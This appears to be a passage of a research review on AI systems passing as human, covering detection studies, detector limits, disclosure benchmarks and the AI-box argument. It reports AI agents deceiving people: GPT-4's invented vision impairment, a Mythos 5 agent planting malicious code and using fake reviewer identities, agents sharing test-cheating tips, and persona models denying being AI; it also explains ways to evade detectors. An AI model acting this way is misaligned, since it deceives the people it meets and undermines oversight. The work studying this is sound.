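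The researchers calculated the judges' *sensitivity* (d′), which compares how often a judge says "the first one" when that is right with how often they say it when that is wrong. A judge who guesses or always says "the first one" scores 0. A judge who says it 65% of the time when it is right and 35% when it is wrong scores 0.77. With 85% and 15%, the score is about 2.1. A negative score means the judge is wrong more often than right.

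| Judge | Author of the AI answers | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

By a rough conversion, people were right about GPT-5's answers 65% of the time when looking for the AI and 55% of the time when looking for the human. GPT-5 judged the same texts and was right roughly 85% of the time on both tasks, so people failed mostly because they missed information that was there.

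People had trouble telling AI answers from human ones partly because many still judged by length. That made sense with GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not. Punctuation and typing errors had become better clues, but these people made little use of them. Frequent chatbot users had adjusted, at least when they were looking for the AI. GPT-4's own score was negative because it picked the longer answer when it had to find the human.

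The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. The classifier learned from labelled examples of the same model's answers, while each person made a single judgment without practice. The texts were also ordinary answers to questions about stories, and nobody had asked GPT-5 to write like a person. A persona prompt that called for typos and loose punctuation would remove two of the best clues, so the 92.5% is weak evidence of how easy it would be to detect a model told to impersonate a person.

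### Readers who know what to look for

Some people are very good at noticing this kind of evidence. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired readers to judge articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by language models. Four readers who didn't use the models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often wrote or edited with the models caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones. These five then judged more articles, 300 in all, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

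The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. The other readers tended to think that models make more, and they were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone.

An individual expert could still be badly wrong. One of the five treated informality as a sign of a human, and caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none once the researchers had told the model to make its writing seem more human. This weakness didn't show in the majority vote because the other four readers used different clues. Someone who receives a message from a stranger usually judges it alone, and informality is one of the first traits people specify in a persona prompt.

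The sample was only five experts, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly. But all four also did well, which suggests that experience with AI writing explains the result. A short course doesn't seem to be a substitute for that experience. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that in experiments with GPT-3, an early language model, training raised readers' accuracy only to about 55%.

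Knowing the subject doesn't help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes running coaches who often couldn't tell an AI's half-marathon plan from a human expert's. In another experiment it covers, 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judging whether news texts were AI-written did no better than chance with any of six models, and their accuracy declined after about 30 texts, apparently because they got tired.

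Readers also tend to assume that a person wrote what they are reading. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers labelled AI-altered posts as human about as often as AI, but they labelled untouched posts as human three times as often as AI. These readers at least knew that AI was a possibility. When a prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to sound like AI, readers still caught 52.6% of the posts it altered, as many as under any other prompt. Models may be unable to identify which of their habits readers have learned to recognize.

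### The computational Turing test

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested models that were instructed to imitate people. They collected real replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit, then had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies to the same messages in the style of the users who had originally replied. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies to tell the two apart.

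When the models had only a description of the user's interests and style, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every site. The description itself made little difference compared with simply asking for a reply. The researchers then *calibrated* the models, which means that they adjusted them to write more like the users. They added one step at a time:

- Ten of the user's earlier replies, as examples of style, lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
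- Other posts by the same user on related subjects lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Further training on human replies had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect.
- Writing 20 replies and keeping the one that a second classifier rated most human usually lowered it by another 5 to 10 points.

After all this, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time, though some of the clues it could use had changed. On X, hashtags and emojis distinguished the models from people at first, and average word length did so after calibration. A score for toxic language was among the best ways to separate the two kinds of text both before and after calibration, and the models continued to differ from people in how much positive or negative emotion they expressed.

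Base models came closer to human text than instruction-tuned ones. This fits the San Diego result that interrogators took rudeness as a sign of a human, since assistant training discourages hostile language. The larger Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

The persona prompt in San Diego made models far more convincing to people, but the descriptions here hardly affected the classifier. A persona can change what people notice, such as slang and reticence, without changing word length.

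Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which the replies that were hardest to detect were less similar in meaning to the user's real reply. This is a problem for researchers who want to simulate particular people, but less so for an impersonator. Two people rarely give the same reply to a post, so a stranger has no reason to expect one reply over another.

The models were small, and most date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the classifier's input was only one sentence, and an impersonator usually has to write many.

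### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out how well the best possible detector could do. Their answer depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, between human text and AI text. Take any property a message can have, such as starting with a lower-case letter. If 60% of an AI system's messages have it and 40% of people's do, the gap is 0.2. TV is the largest gap that any property can produce, however complicated the property is:

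TV = max over E of | P(AI text is in E) − P(human text is in E) |

E is any set of possible texts. If TV is 0, people and the AI system write every text equally often, so a text contains strictly no information about which of them wrote it. If TV is 1, no text could come from both.

A detector gives each text a score and flags the texts above some threshold. The flagged texts are one of the sets E, so the gap between the two flagging rates can't be larger than TV:

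share of AI texts flagged ≤ share of human texts flagged + TV

The usual measure of a detector across all thresholds is its AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. It is also the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts flagged against the share of human texts flagged. To find the limit on that area, let *x* be the share of human texts flagged:

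- As *x* goes from 0 to 1 − TV, the curve can be no higher than *x* + TV. The area under this part is (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV).
- From there on, the curve can be no higher than 1. The area under this part is TV.

The sum simplifies to the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible judge would score the AI text higher in at most 68% of pairs. Practical uses need a much larger TV. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

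A detector's balanced accuracy can't exceed (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between AI and human replies. The 70% to 80% accuracy in the computational Turing test therefore means that the calibrated replies still differed from human ones by a TV of at least 0.4 to 0.6.

The bound is a theorem, but the prediction that detection will become hopeless also assumes that better models have a smaller TV. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with experiments on artificial text and on four sizes of the 2019 model GPT-2, where larger models came closer to the original text. Later evidence is mixed. GPT-5's answers were closer to people's than GPT-4's, but the largest model in the computational Turing test was no closer than the small ones. Developers don't usually try to make an assistant write like an average person, but someone building an impersonator would, so the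 assumption is more plausible for impersonators.

### Evidence from many messages

The bound applies to whatever the detector receives, which may be one message or a hundred. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that this leaves much more room for detection than a TV of 0.2 suggests. If each message is a fresh, independent sample, the TV between whole collections of messages rises towards 1 as the collections grow. To reach an AUROC of ε when a single message has a TV of δ, the best detector needs on the order of

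n = (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

messages. Halving the distance therefore means collecting about four times as many. Detection becomes impossible only if the two sources are exactly alike.

Lower-case letters can serve as an example again. Suppose that they are the only difference between an AI system and people, and that a judge calls an account an AI if more than half of its messages start with one. The table gives the judge's accuracy when half the accounts are AI systems. (The percentages in the headings are invented.)

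| Messages | 60% of AI messages and 40% of human ones, independently | 55% and 45%, independently | 60% of AI accounts and 40% of human ones, in every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 59% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 69% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% | 60% |

The last column describes a consistent persona. The operator decides once how the character writes, for example with the persona prompt "you never use capitals", and every message follows that decision. People also have fixed habits, so later messages add no evidence beyond what the first one gave.

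Chakraborty and colleagues also cover messages that depend on each other. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how closely each message follows the average of the earlier ones, and the number of messages needed for detection rises with ρ. Their proof assumes that the text falls into groups, such as topics, that are independent of each other. That assumption fails for the traits a persona fixes, because the persona affects every topic.

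The operator of an impersonator chooses the persona's age and slang, but probably not its average word length or how often it expresses anger. Those habits come from the model and can vary from message to message, so each new message adds evidence about them. A judge with many messages can also check whether they contradict each other and notice if the writer is never tired or in a bad mood.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs two text detectors on everything a social media account has posted, then calculates the average score, the spread, the extremes, and the share of posts with unusually high scores. It combines these with other signs of how the account behaves.

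Investigators can also compare accounts with each other. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends looking for accounts that form unusually dense networks or become active at the same moments. This can expose even perfectly consistent personas because it relies on what several of them have in common, but it doesn't help someone who has met only one.

### Text detectors

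Commercial detectors now work very well on ordinary AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on imitations by four language models. The best, Pangram, flagged at most about 1% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. An older free detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, so one detector's results are weak evidence about another's accuracy.

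Short texts are harder to classify. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human restaurant reviews as AI-written, and it missed up to 7% of AI reviews and blog posts. GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed up to 20%. Even 50 words is long for a chat message, and the San Diego prompt asked for no more than about six words in most messages.

The research organization Epoch AI came closer to testing impersonation in 2026. It showed three recent models five passages by a well-known writer and asked them to write a new piece in the same style. It then had the models write on the same topics in response to a simple request. All the passages were about 500 words long. The table shows how often the June 2026 versions of three detectors were wrong.

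| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Five examples and an instruction were enough to get a tenth of the texts past the best detectors. Fiction was much harder to disguise, and Pangram missed only 1% of the imitations. The test did not include chat messages.

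Detectors can also fail on text unlike what their developers trained them on. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), classifiers that nearly matched the best on familiar text did much worse when the kind of text or the model that wrote it changed. An operator can switch models in a minute, but a detector's developers may need weeks to collect new examples.

General-purpose language models have recently caught up with specialized detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a document and a simple prompt asking who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents, the same as the specialized detector Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents by people as AI-written, and Pangram flagged none. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the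 prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

Across 61 models, accuracy as judges correlated closely with general ability (0.94). Progress that could produce better impersonators is therefore also producing better judges, as it did when GPT-5 judged its own answers. This doesn't show that judges will stay ahead, because the documents averaged 751 words and the experiment didn't include conversations or models that had to keep up a persona.

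Documents were hardest to classify when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the text. Fable 5.2 recognized the AI prose in 81% of them. Some contained only light edits, which are hard to notice and arguably don't matter. But a fraudster who decides what to say and has a model write it also produces text that combines human ideas with AI prose.

Desai and colleagues also found that models can often name the person who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers that had never been public. A model with this ability might notice that a message doesn't sound like its supposed sender, though the researchers didn't test that. This check would work mainly for people who have published a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

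### False alarms when most accounts are human

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose that it catches 95% of AI accounts and wrongly flags 1% of people, and that a website with 100,000 accounts uses it. If 1 account in 1,000 is an AI, the numbers are:

- AI accounts: 100, of which the detector flags 95.
- People: 99,900, of which it flags 999.

The detector flags 1,094 accounts, and 95 of them are AIs, so about 9% of its flags are correct. If the website closed every flagged account, it would shut out more than ten people for each AI.

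Catching more of the AI accounts would hardly help, because even a detector that caught them all would flag 100 AIs and the same 999 people. Wrongly flagging fewer people would help a great deal. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 person in 10,000, about 90% of the accounts it flagged would be AIs. With the original detector, that share would be about 91% if 1 account in 10 were an AI. Website operators therefore can't judge how far to trust an alarm without knowing how common AI accounts are.

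For this reason, Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding what share of people a detector may wrongly flag, then setting the threshold to match, and only then comparing how much AI text different detectors catch. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text in their tests. On the website in the example, a detector at that limit would still wrongly flag about 500 people.

Such a website would have to measure the rate of false alarms on its own users. The rate of one in 9,687 looks low enough, but it was measured on carefully chosen documents. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had judged human, though AI may have written some of these, so the true rate of false alarms could be lower. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* argues that benchmarks for detecting automated accounts are often too easy because they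 compare bots with randomly chosen people. It recommends comparing bots with people who post just as often.

A second test can clear most of the people whom the first test wrongly flagged. If the website gave the 1,094 flagged accounts another test with the same error rates, about 90 AIs and 10 people would fail both. But this works only if the two tests' errors are independent. Someone who writes stiff, flawless prose may fail every test based on style, and an AI with a consistent persona may pass them all. Checking the account's login times or devices would therefore be a better second test than using another text detector.

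### Tests that a system knows about

A test for machines works as long as people and machines respond to it differently. Someone operating an AI impersonator can often remove that difference after learning what the test measures. Human writers adapt in a similar way. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others didn't. Judges who compared a text from each group picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, a small effect produced by a warning alone.

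A detector that anyone can use helps an impersonator more than a warning would, because the operator can test drafts on it. The computational Turing test used this method to select the best of 20 replies. Rewriting can also help AI text evade detection. Sadasivan and colleagues had language models paraphrase AI text several times. One of OpenAI's early detectors caught all the original passages at a 1% false alarm rate, but only 60% after the paraphrasing. Human raters still gave 89% of the paraphrased passages high marks for grammar or text quality.

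Keeping a detection test secret only delays evasion, because an operator with a thousand accounts can change one habit at a time and see which accounts get removed.

Reverse shibboleths are especially easy to get around because a system can decline to show an ability. It can't make up for missing knowledge or skills that way. So if a request for money suddenly comes from a friend's account, a question about a shared memory is a good test even when the impersonator expects it, unless the impersonator has read the friend's messages.

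A machine can pass other tests, but doing so is expensive. The survey agent built by an expert who knew all the tests went undetected, but it cost far more to run than the survey paid, so nobody would run it for the money. Such a test deters impersonators when passing it costs more than they would gain, and people accept it when it takes them little effort. The same agent would be well worth its cost to someone who wanted to shift a political poll, and that cost will probably fall.

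Requests that involve time or physical presence are harder for an impersonator to meet. A forum could give new accounts little influence until they have taken part for six months, and a bank could ask a customer to come to a branch before it approves a large transfer. For websites whose operators never meet their users, a trusted body could issue a credential only to real people. These requests also burden honest people, particularly newcomers and those who can't travel. And an operator can pay someone to show up at the branch, then have the machine continue the conversation.

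## When AI systems present themselves as human

Premise 3 is that some systems will pass as human, either on instruction or unprompted. Westwood's survey agent is already evidence that they do so on instruction. The unprompted case still needs evidence, which is easy to misread because a model may write "I'm a real person" for several reasons. Its prompt may have instructed it to, it may be playing a role that nobody told it when to stop, the reader's belief may help it finish a task, or it may have lost track of what it is.

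### Impersonation on instruction

In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content, and the researchers told neither the members nor the moderators beforehand. Some comments included invented life stories. One account claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, and another claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers tailored some replies to the poster's age, gender and politics, which a second model guessed from the person's earlier posts.

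According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and no user said they suspected an AI had written them. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, since readers could have had doubts without saying so. But it fits the week-long WhatsApp experiment, in which nearly all the volunteers identified the AI only once they had a reason to look for one.

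The experiment provides little evidence about the model's own willingness to deceive, because its prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. This statement was presumably meant to keep the model from refusing.

When the moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025, many were furious. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it and that the study would have been impossible if people had known. They decided not to publish, and the university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

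Fraudsters also instruct models to pose as people, for romance scams or for phone calls in the cloned voice of a relative. Fraud is better documented than impersonation that a system starts by itself, mainly because its victims lose money and report the loss. A model that poses as a person during a test may leave only a log, which few people outside the developer or the testing body can read. *RealityTest* cites a Variety report that deepfake fraud had cost $200 million in 2025 by April. Fraud figures are good evidence that impersonation does harm, but they can't show what models do unprompted, because a person chose the lie in each case.

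Models very readily obey an order to hide that they are AI. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models 20 versions of the question "Are you an AI?" under 35 prompts, ten times each. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to an order to play Jane, a 20-year-old woman, and never say that she was an AI. *RealityTest* later ran a similar test with questions that real people had written or spoken, using the three text models and three speech models that had most often disclosed that they were AI in its main experiment. The table shows how often the models said clearly that they were AI systems.

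| Instruction to the model | Six text models | Most forthcoming text and speech models |
|---|---|---|
| No role | almost 100% for most | 75–91% |
| A role, with nothing about disclosure | under 50% for most | 52–78% |
| A role, and an order to stay in character | lower still | lower still |
| A role, and an order to hide being an AI | under 1.5% for all | 3–27% |

Gausen and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with "Always disclose you are AI when asked". When the instruction to hide that they were AI came next, the models still disclosed it less than 25% of the time.

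### Personas that leave the question open

The second row of the table is harder to interpret than the last, because nobody told the model to lie. A company that gives its chatbot a name and a personality may never have thought about what it should say when a customer asks whether it is human. Without instructions, the model often responds as if the role includes being a person.

In its main experiment, *RealityTest* put 17 text models and 6 speech models into roles such as a bank's customer service agent, a match on a dating site or an AI companion. The prompts did not mention disclosure. When users asked directly, the text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate at 92%, compared with 66% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and 52% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's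 GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%. All the Google models had among the lowest rates.

In these figures, evasive answers and lies both count as failures to disclose. In the study by Gausen and colleagues, one model replied, "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything", and another said that it was Marcus, "just a regular guy". Only the second model claimed to be human, but neither reply would tell a customer whether they were talking to an AI.

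Whether a model disclosed that it was an AI depended more on how people phrased the question than on which model they asked. In *RealityTest*, phrasing accounted for 26% of the variation in text and the choice of model for 18%. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. A model with a fixed aim of hiding that it was an AI would presumably do so however the question was worded, so the effect of phrasing suggests that most of the models had no such aim. They were also less likely to disclose in scenarios about scams and dating than in customer service, although the prompts didn't mention disclosure in either case. The models seem to have inferred from the setting what kind of character they were playing. This is still worrying, because the truth would help users most in a scam.

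Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose much more often in one scenario and much less often in another.

A model can also mislead people who never ask what it is. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave sixteen openly available models the role of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner or classical musician. Diep then asked each one four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. Over 19,200 responses, models without a human role mentioned being an AI, directly or indirectly, at least 99.8% of the time. In the professional roles they did so 36.2% of the time:

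- Financial advisor: 60.1%
- Small business owner: 34.3%
- Classical musician: 26.5%
- Neurosurgeon: 24.0%

When playing a neurosurgeon, models sometimes described medical school and years of residency. Diep calls this credential fabrication but doesn't claim that the models intended to deceive anyone. That caution is right, because the prompt had given the neurosurgeon 25 years of experience, and a model that repeats its assigned biography is following instructions. Each role also had only one wording, so the gap between the neurosurgeon and the financial advisor may come mostly from the details of the prompts rather than the professions.

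In a second experiment, Diep added one sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt, "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", and disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%. The models could evidently describe themselves truthfully while playing a surgeon, and many did so once the prompt allowed it. They had apparently not treated general honesty as a reason to step out of the role, perhaps because an actor who says "I am a doctor" isn't lying, although the user may not know that the model is playing a role.

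### What the developers' own rules say

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets operators give Claude a different name and personality, but says that it "should never deny being an AI if it is asked directly and sincerely". The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, had a broader default that the assistant "should not mislead the user". Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI bars users from passing off generated content as purely human work to deceive people.

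*RealityTest* provides the best evidence on how well Anthropic's rule works. Claude Opus 4.6 said that it was an AI close to 90% of the time when it had no assigned role, but less than 5% of the time when given a one-sentence instruction to hide this. The other responses didn't necessarily break the rule, because it forbids only denial, while the score also counts evasion. The word "sincerely" in the rule also leaves some room for interpretation, since a person who asks an AI companion whether it is human may be playing along. But a bank customer who asks surely means it, and a model that evades the question complies with the rule's wording without telling the customer whether it is an AI.

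Gausen and colleagues think developers could do better by training a model to adapt its style to a persona while always being honest about being an AI. They rejected a simpler remedy, a standard phrase such as "AI alert" that would always make a system identify itself, because people would have to know the phrase, and anyone who wanted to disable it would know exactly which input to train the model to ignore. Even a model that always answers honestly protects only people who ask whether it is an AI, and in *RealityTest* fewer than a third asked directly.

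### Posing as human to get something done

This worry became famous because of a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit testing the model for OpenAI, wanted to know whether it could get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

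The testers steered the model towards TaskRabbit and asked it to reason out loud, and a person operated the website for it because it couldn't browse. But the model appears to have come up with the excuse itself, and its written reasoning connects the lie to the task. The model really did need help with the puzzle, so by claiming a vision impairment it gave a real limitation a human explanation, as Eugene Goostman's persona did. One exchange with this much human help shows that a model could think of such a lie, but not how often one would.

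A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring hacking ability by having agents find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to its *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of them an agent took action against real people or organizations. One involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

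In the worst of these, a Mythos 5 agent found a public software project on GitHub that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It proposed a change containing hidden malicious code, which needed approval from one of the project's volunteer maintainers. When an outsider warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an unconnected person who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced in Willison (2026), it planned to wait a few minutes before posting "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account thanked the second for its independent verification. The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names and considered starting again with a fresh identity. No maintainer approved the change, and AISI found no evidence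 of harm.

The delay of a few minutes had the same purpose as typing delays in chatbots, since two simultaneous replies would have looked like the work of one author. The agent also pretended to have made a human mistake, though no persona prompt had asked it to. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it replaced the malicious code with a new version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

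AISI says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive, and that this was the first time it had seen such risks "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world". According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". The behavior also conflicts with Anthropic's constitution, which says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with.

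Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is less impressed. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, adding that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. The test conditions partly support her. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended limits. Tricking people is also an ordinary part of hacking, so if a model's training data described real attacks, it also described the use of fake accounts.

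But some agents went outside the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Even if Mitchell's explanation is right, the behavior is just as relevant to premise 3, which doesn't require a system to have plans of its own. In the same episode, the agent left another AI system a fake message in a bot's name, saying that the change had been approved. It seems to have chosen whichever identity its reader was likely to trust, whether human or bot.

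The model would have a better defense if it took the people for part of the simulation, since lying to a character in an exercise isn't the same as lying to a stranger. AISI was unsure at first what the model had believed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

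The second finding weakens the defense most. In the copies, the targets were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct, however poor its reasons. The defense doesn't apply to a model that says an attack would hurt real people and still attacks. Some doubt remains, because a model's answer to a question may not match what guides it during a task. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, draws a similar lesson from the incidents across several developers. He told Scientific American that the problem may be stubborn and not a quirk of one company's training.

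None of this evidence shows how often models use false identities in everyday use. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, but most were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and it doesn't say how many runs included a false identity. The tested models also lacked safeguards that public versions have. AISI's account of the fake identities concerns Mythos 5, while Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes them to "the models", which could be read to include GPT-5.6 Sol.

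Two other reported cases of misbehaving OpenAI agents are less relevant to impersonation because neither clearly involves an agent posing as a person. Fortune (2026) describes agents that took over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips with each other on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covers the company's first reports under a new disclosure framework. The headline case is an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient".

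### Confusion about what it is

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Its instructions described it as a digital agent.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to sign its contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't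 wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team, apparently alarmed at the confusion over its identity.

It recovered after noticing the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff explained that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic said it didn't fully understand why the episode began or how it ended.

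Claudius falsely claimed to be human to people who knew it was an AI, and it had nothing to gain by being believed. It also promised to turn up in a blazer, and its failure to appear would have exposed the claim within hours. Confusion, or a role the model drifted into without instructions, explains this better than an attempt to deceive.

The customers here were colleagues who could correct the model. A stranger who got the same message might have waited for the delivery. A rule against denying that it is an AI would not have helped that customer much, because a model can follow the rule only if it recognizes that it is an AI.

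## What impersonation adds to the problem of containing and supervising AI

Premises 4 and 5 are about what a system gains when people don't know it is a machine. In an older AI safety argument that is easy to confuse with them, a system on a sealed computer could get out by persuading its keepers, who know it is a machine.

### The AI-box argument

The argument answers a simple proposal, which is to build advanced AI on a computer whose only link to the world is a text channel to its programmers, and to let it out once they are convinced it is safe. The reply runs:

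1. A system is useful only if somebody reads its output.
2. Somebody has the power to give it more access.
3. A system much more intelligent than people could find words that make this person want to use that power.

Therefore a sealed computer does not fully contain a system that can talk.

Most of the dispute is about step 3, because people often feel they could keep saying no. In 2002, Yudkowsky challenged two people who felt this way to a role-play. He played the AI and the other person played the keeper, in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky would have to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the keeper hadn't released the AI by the end, but both keepers released it.

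After the second game he wrote down rules for future ones. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The keeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player decides how any test of the AI turns out, so a keeper who asks for a cure for cancer has to accept that the cure works. Neither player may reveal what they said.

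In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, played after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped. His overall record of three wins in five games is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, even if we treat the keepers as a random sample, which they weren't.

The secrecy is a bigger problem than the small number. Yudkowsky keeps the logs secret because, he says, readers would insist that they would not have given in. He may well be right, but without the logs nobody can tell whether the keepers yielded to an argument that a real AI could use or to something that works only in a game, such as curiosity, or the hope that a surprising result would make people take AI risk seriously. Releasing a pretend AI also harms nobody. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

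Other people's games don't settle much either. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, reports winning twice, once as the keeper and once as the AI, and then changing the rules. If a keeper who was sure that nothing could persuade them then let the AI out, such certainty is a poor safeguard, but we still don't know how often it would fail.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) concludes that, past some level of intelligence, an untrusted system should not have two-way conversations. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, mention a very strict form of containment in which the system may only answer a few yes/no questions. Twenty such answers allow about a million different messages, a little over twice as many as four letters do. That limit rules out a persuasive speech, along with most of the work people want from an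 AI system.

None of this involves impersonation. The keeper knows that the other player represents an AI, and tricking the keeper into typing the words that would release the AI doesn't count as a win. The rules also leave out the possibility that a real AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone".

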